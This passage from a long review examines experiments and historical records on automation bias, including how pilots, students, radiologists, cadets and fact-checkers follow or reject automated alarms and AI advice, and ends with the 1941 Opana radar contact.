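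They also interpret their results as evidence that false alarms make people check the aid's silences when the stakes seem high. When the aid was prone to false alarms, participants in the cancer version often checked both its alarms and its silences. But the combined effect of the stakes, the kind of aid and the kind of answer was not statistically significant, so this part of the finding is tentative.

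### How strategies change with practice

A check also takes attention from other work, which is one reason workload matters. In Schuler and Yang's experiment at the University of Michigan, 41 students kept a drifting circle centred with a joystick and searched photographs from a simulated drone for human figures, which counted as threats. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs meant looking away from the circle. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". About 70% of its danger alerts and 84% of its all-clears were right. The researchers didn't tell the students these rates, so the students had to learn them from the feedback after each of 100 ten-second trials.

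Participants checked the aid's judgments less often as the trials went on. In the first 25 trials, they reported a threat without looking after 29% of alerts, and in the last 25 they did so after 54%. The share of all-clears they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Their scores improved by about 30% on the joystick task and stayed about the same for detecting threats. They had learned to use the aid to free up attention, which did little harm to their performance in this task.

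In the first quarter of the experiment, only 4 of the 41 participants followed more than 90% of alerts without looking. By the last quarter about 16 did, and about as many followed fewer than 10% without looking. Most participants were therefore near one extreme or the other, even though the group's average had moved towards the share of alerts that were true, as it would if individuals were probability matching. Bliss, by contrast, found that about 90% of individuals matched. The option to check alerts may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

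Schuler and Yang describe the behavior of people at the low end as "extreme disuse" of the aid. The label is too strong for what they measured, because it would also apply to a participant who looked at the photographs after every alert and then reported all the real threats, even though she was using the alerts to decide when to look.

In a later experiment, Schuler assigned 25 people to each of five conditions with different error rates. Participants adjusted their response to alerts according to how often alerts were true, and their response to silences according to how often silences were right. This is the behaviour recommended in the theory of compliance and reliance, and it is evidence against the idea that false alarms always reduce trust in silence. Participants' behaviour also moved towards the policy Schuler calculated to be optimal. In further work, he found that telling people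 how reliable the aid was made them adjust only slightly faster.

However, people do not weigh all their experience equally. In a simulated farm vehicle with a collision alarm, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* found that recent errors lowered people's trust and their estimates of the alarm's reliability. Distrust of one machine can also spread to another. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had participants monitor two drones at once and found that an unreliable drone reduced both their trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it.

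### Laboratory alarms and real ones

These experiments are weak evidence of how often a real operator will ignore an alarm. Most participants were students, and apart from Breznitz's shocks, they faced only minor consequences for mistakes. In Schuler and Yang's experiment, the total performance bonus was between $1 and $5.

Threats were also very common. Dixon and colleagues' participants faced 40 failures in 40 minutes of recorded trials, and Schuler and Yang's faced a threat about every half-minute. If Schuler and Yang's trials had come at the same pace but with the base rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, a participant would have waited nearly three hours on average for one threat. The experiments also gave participants quick feedback on whether they were right, whereas an operator who dismisses a strange radar contact may never find out what it was.

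Alerts are also more likely to be true when threats are frequent. Yamani describes error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high, but even the least reliable alarms Bliss tested were true 25% of the time, compared with 9% for the excellent detector in the earlier example.

In laboratory experiments, participants know that threats will occur, and they learn from dozens of examples how often the alarm is wrong. A missile-warning officer who sees the first attack alert of her career has no such examples. If she doubts the alert, it is probably because she thinks an attack is very unlikely, and that belief may have nothing to do with the alarm's record. Studies that measure how false alarms change people's opinion of a machine therefore provide little evidence of how people would weigh such a belief against a single alert.

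Testing this would be possible but expensive. Each participant can respond to a first alert only once, so researchers would need many people, each watching a quiet screen for a long time before anything happened. The usual designs lose most of the information such a test would need. Dixon and colleagues excluded the first 20 trials from their analysis as practice, and Schuler and Yang averaged the first 25 together.

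Jackson's experiment with two drones suggests that learned distrust could affect how the officer responds even to her first attack warning. If other equipment in the same room has given her years of false alarms, she may trust the new warning less. In the experiment, people's distrust of one drone spread to a similar drone within one session. It is an open question whether distrust would spread from a faulty radar to a missile warning, which she has much stronger reasons to take seriously.

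## Experiments in which the machine is wrong and the instruments show it

In most of the experiments on false alarms, participants judged an alarm by its record or took time from another task to check it. Mosier and Skitka, two American psychologists who worked with NASA, instead gave participants a machine that was sometimes wrong and instruments that showed when it was. Anyone who read and believed the instruments could avoid every error.

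### The false engine fire

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Their displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, including the system that monitors the engines and announces faults. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the system falsely reported an engine fire, and almost every pilot shut the engine down.

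On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They thought it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

The pilots' memories may explain part of this gap between what they said and what they did. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot with such a memory would not know that he had broken his own rule. These false memories are also a problem for accident investigators, who often have to ask operators what they saw.

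The pilots said that leaving the engine running was the safer choice, although a pilot could defend the shutdown by arguing that ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing one engine.

An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) shows how much automated advice contributed to crews' errors. Crews had to decide which of two damaged engines to shut down, and an electronic checklist that sensed the engines' condition recommended the wrong one. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews with the electronic checklist made the mistake of shutting down an engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist.

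### Students with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did the same work without one. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button within ten seconds.

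Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Over eight flights there were 100 events. The aid did not announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers warned the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right. The students had to judge for themselves how often the aid failed.

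Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed only 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions. Of these students, 23% followed all six and only one followed none.

The table gives the average number of correct responses, taken from Skitka's report to NASA. The figures for the wrong instructions come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.

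| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to mention | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it was wrong. Skitka and colleagues write in their summary that people without the aid did better, which is true only of those 12 events. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, an aid that was wrong on more than about one event in five would be worse than none.

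A student who followed every instruction from the aid and did nothing when it gave none would have scored 88 out of 100. The students with the aid averaged 88.7, less than one event better, even though they also had perfect instruments. They missed about five of the events on which the aid was right, but responded correctly to nearly half of the 12 on which it was wrong.

The students made these errors by following the aid, even though they underestimated its accuracy. The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students put both figures at about 82%, so excessive faith in its accuracy does not explain the errors.

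The students with the aid also gained nothing measurable from the attention they saved. They performed no better with the joystick than the students without the aid, and they found the work just as difficult. Schuler and Yang's participants, by contrast, improved at the joystick as they checked their aid less.

### Crews of two

Skitka tested whether a second person would notice what the first one missed. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid again failed to mention six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told everyone that the aid was quite reliable but could make both kinds of mistake.

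Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

If two people each missed 31% of events, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals should have clearly shown a fall that large, although it could have missed a small benefit. But the co-pilots looked at the same screen as the pilots, got the same false reassurance from the aid's silence, and had sums to do. Two-person rules, including those that some laws impose, have the same problem if both people depend on one machine.

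In a parallel simulator study that Skitka mentions, professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors. No pilots flew alone in that study, so it could not show whether a second pilot helped.

The student experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. Participants who were told that they could check the aid followed 64% of its wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 55%, which was not a reliable improvement. Those told that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and how this leads to errors, followed 43%. None of the instructions reduced the number of unannounced events that participants missed, and adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid did not affect either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) later reported the experiment in a journal.

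### Finding soldiers and identifying targets

A gauge in its red zone is easy to read, but in military identification the evidence against the machine may be a shape in the undergrowth, which people can misjudge even when they look carefully.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also answered. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted it and relied on it more, including when it did not deserve their trust.

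In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments with nearly 275 students, who tended to rely on themselves. The students said they rated automated aids more highly than human ones, yet they were more likely to reject an automated aid when they should have used it. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so an error lowers their opinion of a machine more than of a person.

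These students erred in the opposite direction from Skitka's. One likely reason is that Dzindolet's participants saw the aid fail, while Skitka's could discover a particular failure only by checking the instruments, so those who checked least had the least reason to start. The tasks differed in other ways, and no experiment has compared them directly.

Combat-identification aids are portable versions of identification friend or foe systems. A soldier points a device at someone, and it shows "friend" if it receives the right reply and "unknown" otherwise.

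In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested a combat identification aid with 24 people in a simulated combat task. Participants worked without the aid, with a version that was 67% reliable, and with one that was 80% reliable. Half of them knew these figures, and the other half had to work out the aid's reliability from experience. Those who knew the figures adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability.

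### Why people follow the wrong signal

The false engine fire did not show whether pilots failed to look at the other instruments or looked and believed the message anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by making the contradiction impossible to overlook. Seventy students read a scenario in which they were flying a twin-engine aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. For each choice, they were told how often the computer and the gauges were right and how far away the nearest airport was.

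Students in the engine experiment generally sided with whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In the engine experiment, though, the students' individual averages clustered around two points, with some students favouring the computer by about two to one and others favouring the gauges by as much.

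Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction usually have not checked the gauges, since people give the readings due weight when they cannot miss them. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the students read a calm description that included percentages, whereas a pilot has to decide quickly how far to trust each source. The experiments show that people have no general preference for computers over gauges, but they cannot show where the pilots were looking when the fire message appeared.

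In a later experiment by the same group, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced missed events to lapses in attention, but they attributed wrong actions to people both neglecting information and believing that the aid had better judgement. People may also look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. The pilots' false memories of other fire signs would fit this, although those memories could also have formed later.

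Some apparent deference to computers may be a preference for action. In the student flights, the aid's wrong instructions were always to do something, while the instruments usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. Skitka therefore varied which source indicated that action was needed. In the reactor scenario, 61 students chose whether to order an emergency shutdown. They ordered one in about 68% of choices when the computer recommended it and the gauges looked normal, and in about 69% when the gauges indicated it was needed and the computer found no fault. The preference for shutting down was stronger if a real fault could release radioactivity.

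This result bears on the difference between an unexpected alarm and an unexpected all-clear. The students were quite willing to override the computer's all-clear, even after a second check of the reactor again found nothing wrong. However, shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice, unlike firing on an aircraft. The car scenario is more informative about dangerous actions. Students tended to stop the car on either source's advice in a safe neighbourhood, but the preference disappeared when stopping was itself risky. On that evidence, the air-base commander's doubts about a "civil" label should not make him eager to fire, although he is expecting a drone, whereas the students had no reason of their own to expect a fault.

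The remaining explanation is that people hand over responsibility to the machine. Skitka drew on research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment she cites, people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those working in threes made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. A person who treats an aid as a colleague might also make less effort. Among the students with an aid, those who agreed that it let them offload responsibility missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). The students answered this question after the flights, though, so some may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

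If handing over responsibility causes errors, making people accountable should reduce them, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people. In the group's 2000 experiment, students whom the researchers held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that a researcher's instruction adds little.

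Cummings, an engineer who has studied how operators retarget missiles in flight, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. She argues that the danger is greater if they regard the computer as a legitimate authority. This is an argument about design and ethics, and the cockpit experiments do not test it because nobody in them had to harm anyone.

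Handing over responsibility can cause operators to fail to look, so the two explanations are compatible. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describes how the person, the situation and the machine all affect attention. They found that people watch automation least carefully when they have other tasks at the same time. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Consistent with this, Skitka's third group made fewer errors after learning about the bias but still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

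If inattention is the main cause, an operator who already doubts an alert is in a better position than most of these participants. They had to remember to check a panel to find the contradiction, whereas the radar operator on the mail-plane route already has a conflicting expectation when the "hostile" label appears, which gives her a reason to look further. The participants were more like her colleague, who has no expectation about the four o'clock contact and sees only the label.

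### Whether experts do better

Most of these participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit. The false engine fire experiment is strong evidence that the effect also occurs among experts, who know their instruments and have a professional reason to be careful. The pilots were doing a version of their own job and knew the rule about confirming a fire, but nearly all of them broke it. Because every pilot in the experiment was an expert, we can't tell from it whether expertise made the effect smaller.

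Dratsch and colleagues made that comparison with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls their experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias in this field. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Before rating each one, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

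| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a real difference only among the very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, they were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

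These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions may have helped the radiologists score 80%. Studies that record a first judgement before the advice arrives can separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the percentages to ordinary practice, because the radiologists never used a real product. The review says the fluent, confident language of generative AI might make automation bias worse, but it found no study that tested this directly.

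In their work, fingerprint examiners use a computer that searches a database for prints resembling one from a crime scene and lists them in order of similarity. The examiner then decides whether any of them match. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list before the examiners saw it. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, even though the order carried no information. Spending longer on one print is not in itself a mistake, and it is a sensible habit when the list is normally in the right order.

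That habit makes it hard to judge any expert by such experiments. A pilot's trust in a fire message, like an examiner's trust in a ranking, may come from years in which the equipment was nearly always right. The researchers then introduced an error that such equipment rarely makes, so the pilots' mistake shows only how they would respond to a rare failure. They might respond differently to a system that failed often, and the results from Dzindolet's students suggest that they would if they could see the failures.

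## Experiments in which advice contradicts a stated judgement

In another kind of experiment, participants give an answer, the researcher gives them advice that may contradict it, and they then keep their answer or switch. This is the most direct laboratory measure of how people respond to a machine that contradicts them, because it records their answer before they see the advice. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine did not say what they believed before the fire message appeared, so it is hard to know whether the message changed their minds.

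The main weakness of this design is that it measures the influence of advice crudely, by whether people switch answers. Someone who was 95% sure of an answer and is only 60% sure after seeing the advice counts as having ignored it. In a control room, that loss of confidence might be enough to make an operator cross-check.

### An aircraft task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with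 some features partly or wholly hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time however they described the adviser. Participants did not know this and had little chance of finding out, since the feedback came in the practice rounds.

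How often participants switched after AI advice varied with their AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a single index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge can tell when to check it.

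The curve is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to right answers together with switches to wrong ones, so a switching rate of 25% does not by itself show that people switched too often. The effect is also small. The statistical model that includes AI background has a pseudo-R² of 0.007, where 1 would mean perfect prediction, so background is a poor guide to whether a given person will switch. Very few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 gave fully correct answers to both questions about AI.

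In a more informative analysis, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches that corrected a mistake with switches that created one, among people who had done badly in practice. About half of these switches were corrections for people with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. People who knew more about AI were therefore better at choosing which advice to take. It's not obvious why knowing about AI would help someone recognise a wing tip, and they may simply have been more careful.

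Participants also took some account of their own ability. After AI advice, those who had got all five practice pictures wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right.

### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds.

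According to the published figures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but rejected correct advice about as often. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

These percentages almost certainly include trials in which the advice and the participant agreed, although Kahn and colleagues describe them as covering only trials in which the AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the public should have received AI advice about 1,560 times, and Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 trials. For cadets the expected total is 524, and they count 516. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those trials.

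The paper's regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice, supports this reading. It estimates the chance of following that advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about double the published shares of 3.9% and 9.0%, as expected if half of the advice was wrong.

The problem is more serious than a factor of two when the advice is right. If the count includes every trial with right advice in which the participant did not switch, it includes participants who were right from the start. A cadet who correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, is advised that it is friendly, and keeps her answer has not rejected the advice.

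The table below gives estimates of the figures without these cases. The estimates assume that exactly half of the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the public scored 52% and cadets 77%.

| | Published share | Share of trials with that kind of advice | Share of trials in which that advice contradicted the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 18% | 35% |
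| Cadets followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 8% | 10% |
| Public did not switch to right advice | 45.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Cadets did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 89% | 51% |

The figures in the last column are rough. The cadets' 51% rests on about 60 trials and could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. Time limits and hidden features probably also made first answers less accurate than they would be in practice. If cadets were right only 65% of the time, the 51% would become 68%.

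By these estimates, cadets still followed wrong advice much less often than the public, but they may also have accepted right advice more often. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this second difference, then concluded that the prediction was false. If the cadets did accept right advice more often, they made fewer errors of both kinds, which would still count against the idea that aversion and automation bias lie at opposite ends of one spectrum.

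### Why right advice loses more often than wrong advice wins

On any of these counts, people kept a wrong answer despite right advice more often than they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. A general reluctance to switch answers tends to produce this result, so it does not by itself show distrust of machines. Someone who never switched would reject all the right advice that contradicted them and follow none of the wrong advice. Rejecting right advice will have the higher error rate whenever the rates of switching to right advice and to wrong advice add up to less than 100%.

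A better test of distrust is whether people treat a human adviser differently, and in this experiment they hardly did. Cadets switched in 6.5% of trials with AI advice and 6.1% with a human analyst's advice. For the public, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both ran slightly in the AI's favour. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, so the levels are uncertain. Cadets switched less on either count.)

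Rejecting the advice was also the right policy, because the advice was correct only half the time. Anyone who could identify aircraft better than chance would have lost accuracy by following it. Real decision aids are usually much more accurate, so rejecting their advice as readily would do more harm in an operations room than it did in the survey.

### Whether the cadets had better judgement about AI

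Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI probably made the cadets' trust better calibrated, or closer to what the system deserved, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The obvious alternative is that the cadets trusted themselves more because they were better at the task.

With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The public's 52% in practice, with every feature visible and no time limit, means that the average participant could barely do the task at all. Someone in that position has good reason to take advice. Suppose a participant is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

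*b*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)]

The chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is above 50% whenever *b* is greater than *a*, so the participant should side with whichever is more accurate, the AI or their own judgement. If the average member of the public and the average cadet both guess that the AI is right 70% of the time, that chance is 68% for the member of the public and 41% for the cadet, so only the member of the public should switch.

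Kahn and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for practice scores in their regression, along with age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, and the practice score had no detectable effect. But a five-picture test is a poor measure of ability. A person who can identify 77% of aircraft will get three or fewer out of five right about a third of the time. Adjusting for such a noisy score still leaves much of the real difference in ability. In the larger nine-country sample, practice scores did predict switching.

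The groups also differ in when they were surveyed. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that most people still know little about AI, though they agree that exposure since 2022 accounts for some of the cadets' higher AI scores. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were male, compared with 43% of the public. People who apply to and enter a military academy may also have differed from the public before their training. Comparing new cadets with final-year cadets, or cadets with American students surveyed in the same month, would separate some of these explanations.

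One result does support the researchers' interpretation. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference for this sample of the public (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets were paying attention to information about the adviser, which is a good habit if the information is accurate. In this case, though, participants were told only that testing had taken place, not what the results were, and the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

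Nothing was at stake in either survey. The cadets earned course credit worth 0.1% of the available points for finishing. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

A bigger limitation in applying these results to unexpected alerts is that participants had no prior expectations. The radar operator on the mail-plane route doubts the "hostile" label because of a timetable that the machine doesn't have, but participants in the aircraft task formed their opinions from a picture, and the adviser had supposedly identified the same aircraft. The published results also combine advice to change "friendly" to "enemy" with advice to change "enemy" to "friendly", so they can't show whether people resist an alarm more than an all-clear.

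### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Asking people for probabilities reveals changes of mind that a choice between two answers hides. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the chance that each patient had various chest conditions. For some cases, they also showed the radiologists an AI system's estimates. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

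The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain.

To find out why, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same case with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam read 60 cases under each set of conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The researchers fitted the results to a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

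*log odds with AI = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate + d × log odds without AI*

For someone who follows Bayes' rule and counts only what the AI's estimate adds to her own reading, *b* and *d* both equal 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI's estimate about a quarter of its full weight and their own reading nearly all of its weight. With a *b* of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 99, like an alert from the detector in the earlier example, would multiply them by only about 3.3.

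Underweighting cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough changes too few decisions, but Bayes' rule would also recommend the changes she does make. Agarwal and colleagues instead attribute the harm to radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Treating an AI's estimate as independent evidence can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow that makes her think the chance is 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats that estimate as independent evidence, she will become more worried, because 30% is three times the usual rate. But if the AI's estimate already takes the same shadow into account, it should reassure her. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that treating the two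 sources as independent pointed in the wrong direction in about 21% of readings, and in those readings the AI did make the radiologists less accurate.

An air-defence operator who studies the same radar track as the classification software is in a similar position. The mail-plane operator, however, has a timetable that the software lacks, and she would be right to treat it as separate evidence.

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment followed most wrong suggestions, which seems to contradict these results. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Dratsch's participants saw ten correct ratings before any wrong ones and never read the same case unaided, while Agarwal's saw probabilities from a real system. Giving the machine's advice even a little weight can also change a decision when the person's own opinion is close to the borderline.

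### Distrust or overconfidence

People may keep their own answer despite a machine's advice because they underrate the machine or because they overrate their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tried to separate these explanations in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

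The fact-checkers saw the AI's rating before giving their own, so the experiment did not record a first judgement for the AI to contradict. This makes it a useful check on the aircraft task, where people may have kept their answers partly to be consistent, especially since the researchers reminded them of those answers. The fact-checkers had not committed to an answer, but they still responded too little to the AI.

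Participants were right 73.5% of the time overall, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI's rating was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they were adding information of their own. But when its rating was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a rating of 100% than on one with a rating of 50%. They still deferred too little even though they checked less, whereas the cockpit experiments might suggest that people who check less will defer more.

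The researchers attribute the problem almost entirely to overconfidence. When participants were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they were certain it was true, it was false 16% of the time. Participants responded about right to the AI's ratings but gave their own information too much weight. The radiologists had shown the reverse pattern. The fact-checking result assumes that three measures of effort (time spent, clicks on a search link, and participants' own reports of using outside sources) capture how the AI's rating affected what people learned. The researchers did not include this analysis in their preregistered plan.

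Operators need to see the machine's record if they undervalue the machine, or their own record if they overvalue their own judgement. The practice feedback in the aircraft task gave participants a little information about their own performance, and those with poor scores switched more often.

People's judgement also adds less as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, in the fact-checking task. The best division of labour would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every decision to the AI. Operators who have information the machine lacks could still add more than these fact-checkers, who had little to draw on besides a search engine.

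### Stated trust and behaviour

Surveys of soldiers often ask whether they trust a machine, which is much easier than staging a disagreement with it. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), a conjoint experiment in the US military. In this kind of experiment, people respond to descriptions of hypothetical cases whose details the researcher varies at random. By Kahn and colleagues' account, this and related work on cadets found military respondents who trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how to use and oversee it. Such an experiment can show which features of a system make officers say they trust it, but not what they will do when it contradicts them.

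In the cadet study, cadets scored 0.61 on the trust scale and the public 0.59, although cadets switched only about half as often. Despite their similar scores, the two groups held different opinions. Cadets were more likely both to find AI exciting and to call it dangerous. Among the public, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than people was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, slightly more disagreed than agreed. In the regression, a participant's score for attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

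The radiologists' answers differed even more from their behaviour. During the experiment, they as a group gave the AI's estimates about a quarter of the weight that was warranted. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought that the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice.

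## Records of disbelieved attack warnings

Officers who watch for a major attack on their country may spend their whole careers expecting none. Researchers can hardly reproduce that belief in a laboratory, but archives and official inquiries record several occasions when a warning contradicted it. In most of them, the people on duty doubted the warning. They were usually right, but in one case the attack was real and the result was disastrous.

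### The Opana radar contact

Just after seven on the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw a very large echo on their radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii, indicating aircraft about 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the army's information centre, where most of the staff had gone to breakfast, and reached Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with almost no experience of the work. Tyler expected a flight of American B-17 bombers from California that morning, and he told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, where bombs began to fall about 35 minutes after the call.

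Tyler was right to expect bombers from California, and they arrived during the attack. But a dozen bombers would not normally produce so large an echo, and it came from the north, while California lies to the north-east of Hawaii. Accounts differ on how clearly the operators conveyed the echo's size. Neither the radar nor any other equipment Tyler had could identify whose aircraft they were, so he was not overruling a machine's classification. He attributed the echo to the bombers without checking whether that explanation fitted.

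Tyler and the operators testified to official inquiries, so the main facts are well established. Their accounts of what they thought at the time are less reliable because they gave them after learning what the echo had been.

### Two types of sensor

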